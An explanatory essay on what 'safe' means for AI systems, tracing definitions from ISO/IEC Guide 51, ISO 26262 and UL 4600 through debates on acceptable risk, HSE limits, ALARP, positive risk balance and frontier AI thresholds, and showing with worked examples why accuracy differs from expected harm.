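# What "safe" means for an AI system, and why accuracy and a clean record do not establish it

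## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

In engineering, a system is safe when the risk of harm from its use is low enough to be acceptable. Safety in this sense comes in degrees and requires judgement, because some risk always remains and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The definition comes from work on machinery, chemicals, consumer goods and vehicles. Safety engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where others use the word more loosely.

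Accuracy, a clean record and safety are easy to confuse in an AI system. The maker of a program that checks hospital prescriptions for dangerous doses may report that it is 99% accurate, that it has never hurt anyone, and that it is safe. The accuracy figure describes how the program did on a set of test cases. The clean record describes what has happened so far in the hospitals that have used it. The claim of safety concerns what could happen from now on, how bad it would be, and whether the people at risk should accept that risk. Specialists blur these claims too. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records no single agreed definition of safety. The notions raised there included a chatbot that does not make things up and a car's "miles driven without accident".

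### The basic terms

Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment, such as kidney failure after an overdose. Wider definitions include damage to rights and institutions. A hazard is a state of a system, or a source within it, that can lead to harm under some conditions. An overdose order that the program has wrongly approved is a hazard even before a nurse gives the drug. Severity is how bad a harm is, so a death is more severe than a rash. Exposure is how often people or things are in a position to be harmed, which a hospital might measure in prescriptions per year.

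Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish Guide 51 for people who write safety standards. Its current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), divides the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose a hospital issues 50,000 prescriptions a year and the program passes a dangerous dose once in every 10,000, or five times a year. If a pharmacist catches four of the five, one patient a year gets an overdose. In a hospital with the same program and workload but no pharmacist, five patients do, so the risk is five times as high.

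Driverless cars follow the same pattern. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) treats a collision with a pedestrian as a hazard latent in all public traffic. The hazard becomes a hazardous event only when a car that fails to slow down properly is near a pedestrian, and it leads to harm only if nobody controls the situation in time.

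Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct on a given set of test cases. A model that gets 990 of 1,000 test prescriptions right is 99% accurate. Reliability is how consistently a component or system does what its specification requires. A dose checker that always applies the hospital's table of limits is reliable, even if one of those limits is wrong.

An incident is an event in which harm occurred or, on wider definitions, nearly occurred. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves the word for actual harm and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". techUK, a British trade association, summarises the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. This usage can confuse engineers, for whom a hazard may be present from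 the first day, before anything has happened.

### From Lowrance to the standards

The idea that safety is a judgment about risk goes back, in most accounts, to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. Davis (1976) argued in *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial on the book, that judging safety is not a task for technical experts. Their job is to work out how large a risk is, and the public or its representatives must then decide whether to accept it. On this view, an engineer who calls the dose checker safe has measured its risk and judged that risk acceptable, but has special authority only for the measurement.

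The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), uses the same division. It calls the evaluation of risk "an empirical scientific activity" and says that judging safety depends on the background of the society concerned. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a 1986 guide to standards vocabulary.

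Later papers sometimes misdate the definitions of safety in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects*. The second edition (1999) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the third (2014) as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote the 2014 phrase but date it to 1999. The error does not affect their argument, because the 2014 drafters declared "acceptable" and "tolerable" synonymous for the guide's purposes. Dropping "of harm" also changed little, because the definition of risk already included harm.

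The definition of harm did change. In 1990 it covered physical injury and damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment. The 2014 edition removed the word "physical" before "injury" and noted that safety can extend to long-term health consequences.

Carmakers work with a narrower definition. ISO 26262, whose current vocabulary is in ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", where a risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Harm means physical injury to persons, and a hazard is a source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour. These definitions assume that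 a vehicle will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, fills part of the gap this leaves by adding hazards from incomplete specifications and from technical limits, such as a sensor's range.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves the definition of acceptable risk to the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A vehicle is safe if the risk that remains after protective measures is acceptable under that definition. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives the people who write the safety case considerable latitude. It also requires them to consider the risk of the whole vehicle, whereas carmakers following ISO 26262 usually work through hazards one at a time.

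| Document | Meaning of "safety" or "safe" | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, 1990 | "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | physical injury; damage to health or property |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, 1999 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | as in 1990, plus damage to the environment |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | as in 1999, without the limit to "physical" injury |
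| ISO 26262, 2018 | "absence of unreasonable risk" | physical injury to persons |
| UL 4600 | acceptable risk after mitigation, as the safety case defines it | "loss": death or injury of people or animals; damage to property or the environment |

### Why none of them demands zero risk

ISO/IEC wrote in 1990 that "there can be no absolute safety", and kept the sentence in 1999. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the same idea as a basic principle of the car standard, under which engineers can in practice eliminate unreasonable risk but not all risk. Components fail, and as Nolte and colleagues point out, developers cannot foresee at design time every situation a driverless car will meet on open roads. Engineers call the risk that remains after all protective measures residual risk.

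Even where a designer could eliminate one risk, doing so would often sacrifice too much of the system's benefit. A dose checker that blocked every prescription would never pass an overdose, but patients would go without their medicine. An over-cautious car provides less of the mobility people wanted it for. Caution can also create new risks. When a robotaxi's software can't determine how to proceed, the car may stop in its lane to avoid a crash and hold up a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had injured a person, but delaying an ambulance or fire crew puts the people waiting for it at risk.

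So the standards require a tolerable level of risk. How a society sets that level is a separate problem, and legislators have added their own definitions. Outside engineering, "safe" tends to mean free of risk. Nolte and colleagues cite the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines it as "not in danger or at risk", and warn that rules based on this absolute notion could leave developers in legal uncertainty or keep automated vehicles off the road altogether. In 2014, ISO/IEC called the popular reading a misunderstanding. It advised against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add no information, and preferred "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". A maker who tells patients that the dose checker is safe may mean that the residual risk is tolerable, but many patients will think there is no risk.

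### Habli's definition for AI

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Ibrahim Habli works on the assurance of autonomous systems at the University of York. His definition of AI safety is the closest to these standards, since it keeps the 1990 wording and adds the cause of the harm.

"Freedom from" defines safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. Habli also offers an affirmative version, "protection from", which emphasizes the safeguards that produce this freedom. Safety is rarely certain under either definition. An engineer can claim it only with a degree of confidence that depends on how well the safeguards work and on the assumptions the engineer has had to make.

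Calling a risk "unacceptable" raises the questions of whom it must be acceptable to, and in light of what other considerations. Habli regards these as social questions and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer them. Risk is technically likelihood multiplied by severity, but Habli denies that calculating it yields an objective truth, because some of the inputs are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or what users will actually do with the tool. This departs from the 1976 division between estimating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable. If the estimate also depends on judgement, scientists cannot simply give the public a number and leave the rest to them.

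"Caused by" covers direct effects, such as those of software that steers a car, and indirect effects, such as those of software that advises a doctor who then makes the decision. The cause can also lie much earlier, as when a language model gives unsafe advice about a medicine because its training data included the manufacturer's promotional material. Specialists classify unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. Harm can also be intended without being malicious, as with a surgeon's incision, which the expected benefit may justify.

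The word "use" has the largest consequences, because it covers the software and hardware around a model, the physical surroundings, the people who work with it, and the institution, which may be relying on the technology to make up for a staff shortage. That is why the dose checker carried a different risk in each of the two hospitals. *Science of Safe AI* reports that its participants agreed on this point, though on little else. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but may do real harm in the home of somebody who needs assistance. Scale also matters, because a fleet of cars that share one faulty decision-making program does more damage than one bad driver.

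If safety depends on how a model is used, a model with no stated use is hard to call safe or unsafe. Habli sees this as the main problem with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whose developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose. A hospital can specify a purpose itself, but it will rarely have enough access to the model and its training data to estimate how likely harm is.

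Habli names two difficulties that AI adds to the definition of safety. No one has managed to specify fully what people want from the technology, and the models are opaque, which makes it hard to trace an output to its cause.

### Which harms count

Habli's phrase does not define harm, and people who work on AI safety disagree about what it includes. ISO 26262 gives the narrowest answer, physical injury to people. Habli's own answer has shifted. In the March 2024 draft, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024), he wrote that AI safety should be "both expansive and specific" and should consider harms "from social bias to physical accidents". The published version drops those words. It keeps physical and psychological harm at the centre and calls discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions serious "regardless of whether they fall within the scope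 of AI safety" or under the heading of responsible or ethical AI.

Others use "safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophes from advanced systems, such as large-scale attacks carried out with an AI's help or a loss of human control. Much current policy work leans toward this usage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common danger thresholds for the companies that build the most capable models, covering cyber misuse, biological misuse, and AI that automates AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the largest official survey of the evidence, had more than 100 contributing experts and covers only general-purpose AI.

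Defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe is too narrow to describe the research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs. They argue that a focus on existential risk excludes researchers who come to safety from other directions, misleads the public about the field, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. Their sample somewhat favours their conclusion, because one of their three safety search terms was "robust", which made papers on noisy data almost certain to appear, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The review shows that a large body of ordinary safety research exists, but it is not a reliable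 measure of how much of the field that research makes up.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad reading. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias and loss of privacy as well as terrorism and rogue AI. They compare this view with a "Catastrophic Conception" and an "Engineering Conception", on which AI safety consists of applying safety engineering methods. They ask which of the three best explains why the field's central projects belong together, and which would do the most to reduce harm.

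Their argument about explanation starts from what researchers already do. Work on making models robust, or on understanding their inner workings, concerns today's systems as much as future ones, so a definition tied to future catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude much of it. Such a definition would also separate problems that share a cause. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what their training text contains. The engineering reading fails because it excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to act against people.

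In their argument about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses its projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second first filters for catastrophic subject matter and the third for engineering methods, so both pass over some good projects. The filter for catastrophes would also let companies talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, even without a filter, the first community would put catastrophes first if work on them prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not.

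This second argument is weaker than the first because it is nearly true by definition. A community that correctly ranks all projects by harm prevented will do at least as well as one that ranks only some of them. Real funders cannot rank projects that well, and a narrower scope may keep work on rare, extreme harms from being crowded out by work whose results are easier to measure. Even the broad reading excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to help people flourish, unless the aim is to reduce harm.

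Safety engineers who want a more specific meaning worry more about vagueness than about which harms are listed. Khlaaf and West, writing about military AI, hold that no standard method exists for assessing "general" safety, and that looking for one would make the evaluation of risk intractable. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against stated requirements rather than a generic vehicle. Once the hazard, the setting and the tolerable level of risk are specified, established techniques can test a safety claim and may show it to be false. A promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" cannot be tested like that if it gives no figure and does not define catastrophe. Khlaaf and West also object to AI companies using terms such as "safety case" for looser procedures, since officials may assume that a system meets the standards those terms usually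 imply.

Some work on catastrophic risk has since begun to address this complaint. Anterola and colleagues derive their cyber and biological thresholds from expected harm, using an explicit model of how the harm would occur. For automated AI research, they fall back on the observed rate of AI progress, a much less direct indicator of harm.

A specific list of harms can still be long. Koopman and Widen, who come from safety engineering and law, want to widen the definition of loss to include "negative societal externalities" such as the blocked fire engines. They also imagine driverless cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Many people would find that unacceptable even though net harm falls. They therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of stated constraints, only one of which is a limit on total risk. Nolte and colleagues think the existing formula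 for risk can stay if harm includes violations of the values of the people affected, such as mobility or legality.

The two groups are also partly answering different questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which research belongs to a field, while the engineers ask when a particular system is acceptably safe. The field can be as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want even if everyone who calls a system safe specifies which harms they mean.

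A claim that a system has a clean record also needs to specify which harms it counts. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes violations of human rights and breaches of labour law as well as injury, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. A recruitment program that had rejected qualified applicants because of their sex for five years would have a clean record if harm meant only physical injury, but a long history of incidents under the OECD's definition.

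## How a level of risk is judged acceptable

After deciding which harms count, an engineer still has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable. Safety engineers test for this in five steps. They list the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of each, compare the result with a criterion, reduce any risk that doesn't meet it, and judge the risk that remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes much the same cycle in international standards, which call for an organisation to set its criterion at the planning stage. Setting it early matters because an organisation that has seen the results can pick a criterion it has already met.

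### Rating a hazard

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies the first steps to AI. The assessor starts with the operating conditions, including the application, its users and the people it affects, and asks what could go wrong in each combination. One example is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. It may miss a cancer on non-white skin or call it benign.

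Khlaaf rates such hazards on scales adapted from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The standard has four categories of severity and five of probability, and each combination has a risk level. Khlaaf rates the classifier 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence, which is a high risk under the standard.

| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
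|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High (skin-cancer classifier) | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers then try to lower the hazard's rating. Under the standards, design changes come first, then protective devices, and warnings to users last. The classifier's developer could retrain it on more representative images. A clinic could have a dermatologist review every negative result. As a last resort, the label could state which skin tones the developer had tested. If these measures made a missed cancer "remote", the rating would fall to 2D, a medium risk. Somebody would still have to decide whether to accept that risk, because the table only ranks it.

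The ratings are less exact than they look. Khlaaf does not cover how to estimate likelihood and calls it an open problem for AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The classifier's 2B rating is therefore an illustration, not a measurement. The likelihood bands are also wide. In another of Khlaaf's examples, a biased language model, "occasional" runs from one in 1,000 to one in 10, so two hazards could get the same rating even if one is almost a hundred times as frequent as the other. Severity takes judgement too. A missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1. Moving the classifier to that category would not change its risk level while the hazard is "probable", but would raise it from serious to high if the hazard were "occasional".

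A table of this kind also rates hazards one by one, but a system with forty medium risks may be more dangerous than one with a single high risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers' safety frameworks also often leave out how to combine risks, and it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model.

### Fixed limits on individual risk

Some industries judge whether a risk is acceptable against a numerical limit. In US aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

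Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, uses limits on a person's chance of being killed in a year. Under HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers, whatever the benefits. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these limits, a risk is "tolerable" if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE has a separate limit for disasters. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

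HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", which ISO/IEC treats as synonyms. For HSE, a tolerable risk is one that society will live with to secure a benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. Individuals may still object to it.

The argument for fixed limits is that fairness gives everyone a right to some protection, however much other people would gain from the danger. HSE also warns that limits can push assessors toward unrealistic worst-case scenarios, which alarm people or make industry spend heavily for small gains. It adds that the limits rarely have any practical effect. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

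A low average risk can also hide a greater risk to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, a level of risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk.

The dose checker shows that two risks can both fall within the limits even when one is five times the other. One patient a year got an overdose in the hospital where a pharmacist backed up the checker, compared with five in the hospital without that backup. Suppose each hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and one overdose in 50 is fatal. A patient's yearly chance of dying this way is then 1 in 500,000 in the first hospital and 1 in 100,000 in the second. Both risks are in the tolerable region by HSE's figures, so the limits alone would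 rule out neither hospital.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Risks in that middle region are judged by whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce them. The British test comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"* (the initials stand for "as low as reasonably practicable"). The operator may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert.

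This tilts the comparison toward safety. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from the rule of thumb that a precaution should be taken even if it costs up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. Suppose the second hospital values preventing the four overdoses at £150,000 a year, and the pharmacist's checks that would prevent them would cost £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the checks. With a factor of two, the hospital would have to introduce them because they cost less than £300,000.

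The test can require further reductions in risks that are already below the limit, which a fixed number cannot do. Its weakness is that HSE has no formula for what counts as "gross" and judges case by case. HSE also says that the courts have given little guidance on what the duty means. Comparing costs and benefits alone would set no upper bound on risk, so HSE combines the comparison with limits.

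HSE expects operators to start from established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine, and does not let them use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. That works well for familiar hazards. When a hazard is new, operators have less good practice to copy and must rely more on estimates of probability, which are the weakest part of the assessment for AI. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would avoid the estimates but ignore cost. In HSE's example, a furniture factory would have to be as clean as one making medicines.

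### Positive risk balance

A developer can avoid arguing about absolute levels of risk by comparing the new system with what it replaces. Carmakers call this criterion "positive risk balance", meaning that the automated vehicle causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen trace its use in the car industry to a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. The commission also proposed other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable, but the industry usually focuses on positive risk balance. A similar principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art.

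Human driving is an appealing benchmark for robotaxis because people already live with its risks. A fair comparison has to account for the drunk drivers, old cars and bad weather that contribute to the human death toll but that a robotaxi company may avoid. It also has to account for the journeys that robotaxis replace. Koopman and Widen point out that buses and trains are far safer than cars, so robotaxis that were exactly as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths by drawing passengers away from public transport.

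Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a limit for safety-critical AI because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason to consider the kinds of failure as well as their number, but a weaker reason to ignore the number, since a fatal overdose does the patient the same harm whether a person or an AI caused it.

Developers of general-purpose models make a looser comparison, which they call marginal risk, against a baseline that may be human performance, the world before the model, a competitor's model, or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase looks small while the total rises unnoticed. If every release added 5% to the risk of the one before, ten releases would raise the risk by 63%, even though each would pass a test that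 allowed a 5% increase.

### Constraints and the pedestrian example

Koopman and Widen's main objection to positive risk balance is that cars could halve road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. This objection would hold even with a perfect baseline. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, 8,000 of them pedestrians. With the new cars, it has 20,000 deaths, 16,000 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else have fallen from 32,000 to 4,000. The risk balance is strongly positive, although walking has become more dangerous.

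Koopman and Widen also object to a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction clear. Even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions and made roads safer overall, the manufacturer would still have automated a breach of traffic law.

The constraints they propose instead can include a positive risk balance and caps on total risk, on the risk from a particular hazard, or on the exposure of a particular group. A system has to meet all of them, so a large gain on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

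A defender of positive risk balance can reply that if a regulator keeps these cars off the road, 8,000 pedestrians a year are spared but 28,000 other people die who would have lived. Those deaths are harder to see because they happen in ordinary crashes that nobody blames on the regulator, but they matter just as much. Somebody who did not know whether they would be walking or driving next year would choose the new cars.

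How good this reply is depends on who the pedestrians are. If everybody walks and rides in similar proportions, each person's own risk of dying on the road halves, and the reply holds. It fails for children, old people and anyone who cannot afford a car if they walk a great deal and seldom ride, because their risk roughly doubles and they get little in return. The reply also assumes that the only choices are these cars or none. A regulator might be able to allow them on motorways, where few people walk, while the manufacturer improves how they detect pedestrians. But in this example, each year without the cars means a net 20,000 more deaths, so a regulator who insists on repairs first should say how long they are likely to take.

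Fixed limits on individual risk would also allow these cars. The yearly risk of dying as a pedestrian, averaged over the population, rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 19,000. HSE did not write its limits for road traffic, but both figures are below the 1 in 10,000 it allows for the public. Since the cars would also pass a test of net risk, only a rule about the distribution of harm would stop them, which is the best argument for Koopman and Widen's approach.

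The proposed definitions take constraints from "stakeholder requirements" but contain no rule for resolving conflicts between requirements or for limiting how many deaths a constraint may cause. Any organised group could present a preference as a constraint and block a system that would save thousands of people. A workable version would require a net improvement, limit how much worse off any group may become, and require whoever sets that limit to publish how many additional deaths they expect it to cause.

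### Who bears the risk and who decides

Better crash data cannot settle the dispute in the pedestrian example, which is over how to weigh one group's deaths against another's. Khlaaf and West find the same problem in the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The total time disabled is the same, but a society that gives more weight to heavy individual losses will consider the first case worse, and measurement cannot determine whether it should give them that weight.

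Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whether the people exposed to it consent and benefit. HSE's risk limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. A worker at a chemical plant has a wage from the plant and some choice about working there, while a family next door may have neither.

Starr concluded that in a democracy the expert's role ends with quantifying the risk, and that experts who also decide whether it is acceptable are a mark of autocracy. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken on that decision, particularly for military systems, where they cite an arms race with China to justify lower standards. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

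Britain's numerical limits on risk are based on social judgements. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its guidelines on tolerable risk in response. It based its limit for large industrial accidents on the risk from a group of installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers had decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE then applied the same limit to other major sites.

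The British public had only an indirect role in judging these risks acceptable. Ministers made the Canvey Island decision, and HSE's 1999 consultation on its wider framework drew a little over 150 responses, many of them on behalf of several parties. Khlaaf and West say that US safety thresholds came largely from "broad democratic deliberations", a phrase that would overstate the public's role in Britain. The British process is still very different from a company setting its own limit, because voters can remove a government.

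Society's judgement of whether a risk is acceptable can differ from how the public feels about each accident. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, suggests that people will judge an automated car by asking whether they would have avoided each crash themselves. Koopman offers this as a hypothesis and gives no data. If it is right, the public might reject a car that killed half as many people as human drivers do, because its fatal crashes looked easy to avoid. A regulator therefore has to consider both whether people do accept a risk and whether they should.

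### Is "safe" too elastic to check?

If acceptability depends on social judgement, a critic may object that "safe" can mean whatever a society or company wants. HSE partly concedes this, saying that a risk unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another, and that a country at war may tolerate risks it would refuse in peacetime. It also calls its numerical limits guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense. UL 4600 gives manufacturers even more latitude by allowing them to write their own definition of acceptable risk.

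The objection is right about choosing a criterion but not about applying one. Suppose a hospital's board, with patients' representatives, decides before a trial that the dose checker may expose no patient to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 200,000. People who think the limit too lax can still investigate whether the program meets it, and may find that it does not. By the figures above, only the hospital with a pharmacist meets the limit. Nobody can check a claim that a system is "safe" unless the person making it says what the limit is, who set it, and when.

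### Numerical tolerances for advanced AI

Developers of the most capable models are especially open to this objection. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards, instead of limits on probability and severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk, and recommends safety margins and deliberation among many interested groups. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An outsider cannot tell from that wording how large a chance of catastrophe the company would accept.

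Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm AI adds through cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each successful attack does, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. They compare the result with two benchmarks, $500 million and $1 billion of added harm a year. The higher figure comes from a California statute, but they acknowledge that the statute applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total.

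They applied the model to an AI about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. To keep the added expected harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what an openly sold service would give them, or to 0.74% for a limit of $500 million. Both figures imply that open sale would add roughly $67 billion of expected harm a year. Most of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses. Their starting estimate for global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The dollar figures therefore show how a risk tolerance could work, but they are a poor basis for approving or banning a particular AI model.

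Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network at a rate distinguishable from zero, rather than basing the trigger on dollar figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Outside evaluators can check a result like this, but it measures what a model is able to do rather than how much harm it causes.

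The rule is also stricter than it looks. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But the lower end of the interval they chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, is above zero after a single success, however many attempts fail. They propose no number for biological misuse because they found the evidence too limited to support one.

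## Why accuracy does not measure the risk of harm

Checking an AI system against a limit on risk requires an estimate of how much harm the system will cause. Accuracy is easier to measure because it requires only test cases and their correct answers, but it doesn't account for how much harm each error causes. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, point out that anyone who judges a model by its accuracy is treating every error as equally harmful, which real errors never are.

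### The two formulas

Suppose a model can make several kinds of error, such as missing a sick patient or raising a false alarm about a healthy one. Let p₁, p₂ and so on stand for the share of all cases in which each kind occurs. Let s₁, s₂ and so on stand for the average severity of the harm that follows from each kind, in deaths, pounds or points on a scale. Then:

accuracy = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + …)

expected harm per case = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

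Accuracy counts every error once, whatever its consequences. Expected harm multiplies the frequency of each kind of error by its severity before adding them up. It can also be written as a product:

expected harm per case = (1 − accuracy) × average severity of an error

Expected harm is the error rate times the average severity of an error, and accuracy gives only the error rate. The more accurate of two models therefore has lower expected harm if their errors are about equally severe on average, but it may have higher expected harm if its errors are more severe.

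Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher, has proposed defining safety as the reduction of both the risk of harm and the uncertainty about harms. Suppose two tools are each expected to miss five patients a year. One has been used for years in many hospitals, and its users are confident of the figure. The other is new and might miss none or ten. Their expected harm is the same, but under Varshney's definition the new tool is less safe until somebody learns more about it.

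If a hospital can list the possible outcomes and give each a sensible probability, expected harm already takes account of uncertainty, because it averages over those outcomes. The hospital should not then accept more expected deaths to get a more predictable number. With a new AI system, however, it often can't list all the outcomes or give them sensible probabilities, and the calculation leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of. Varshney's addition is most useful as a reason to keep testing, and to prefer the better understood of two tools whose estimated harm is similar.

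### A triage tool with 99% accuracy

Suppose a hospital wants a tool to screen 10,000 patients, 100 of whom need a doctor at once. Model A misses 40 of the 100 and raises 60 false alarms. Model B misses 5 but raises 495 false alarms. The hospital decides that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so it gives them weights of 1,000 and 1. The table adds two useless tools for comparison, one that never raises an alarm and one that always does.

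| Tool | Missed patients | False alarms | Accuracy | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 99.0% | 40,060 |
| Model B | 5 | 495 | 95.0% | 5,495 |
| Always "no danger" | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100,000 |
| Always "danger" | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 9,900 |

Model A makes a fifth as many errors as Model B, but its average error is about 36 times as severe, so it causes about seven times as much expected harm. Because 99% of the patients are not in danger, a tool that never raises an alarm is as accurate as Model A without examining anyone. A tool that always raises an alarm is right only 1% of the time, but by these weights it causes a quarter as much harm as Model A.

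The two models might be the same program with different settings. Many such programs estimate each patient's probability of being in danger and raise an alarm above some threshold. A threshold of 50% gives the highest accuracy. At that threshold, the program raises no alarm for a patient with a 10% chance of being in danger, because it will be correct nine times out of ten. But if a missed emergency counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should raise an alarm whenever the probability is above 1 in 1,001. A developer who tunes a tool for accuracy is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

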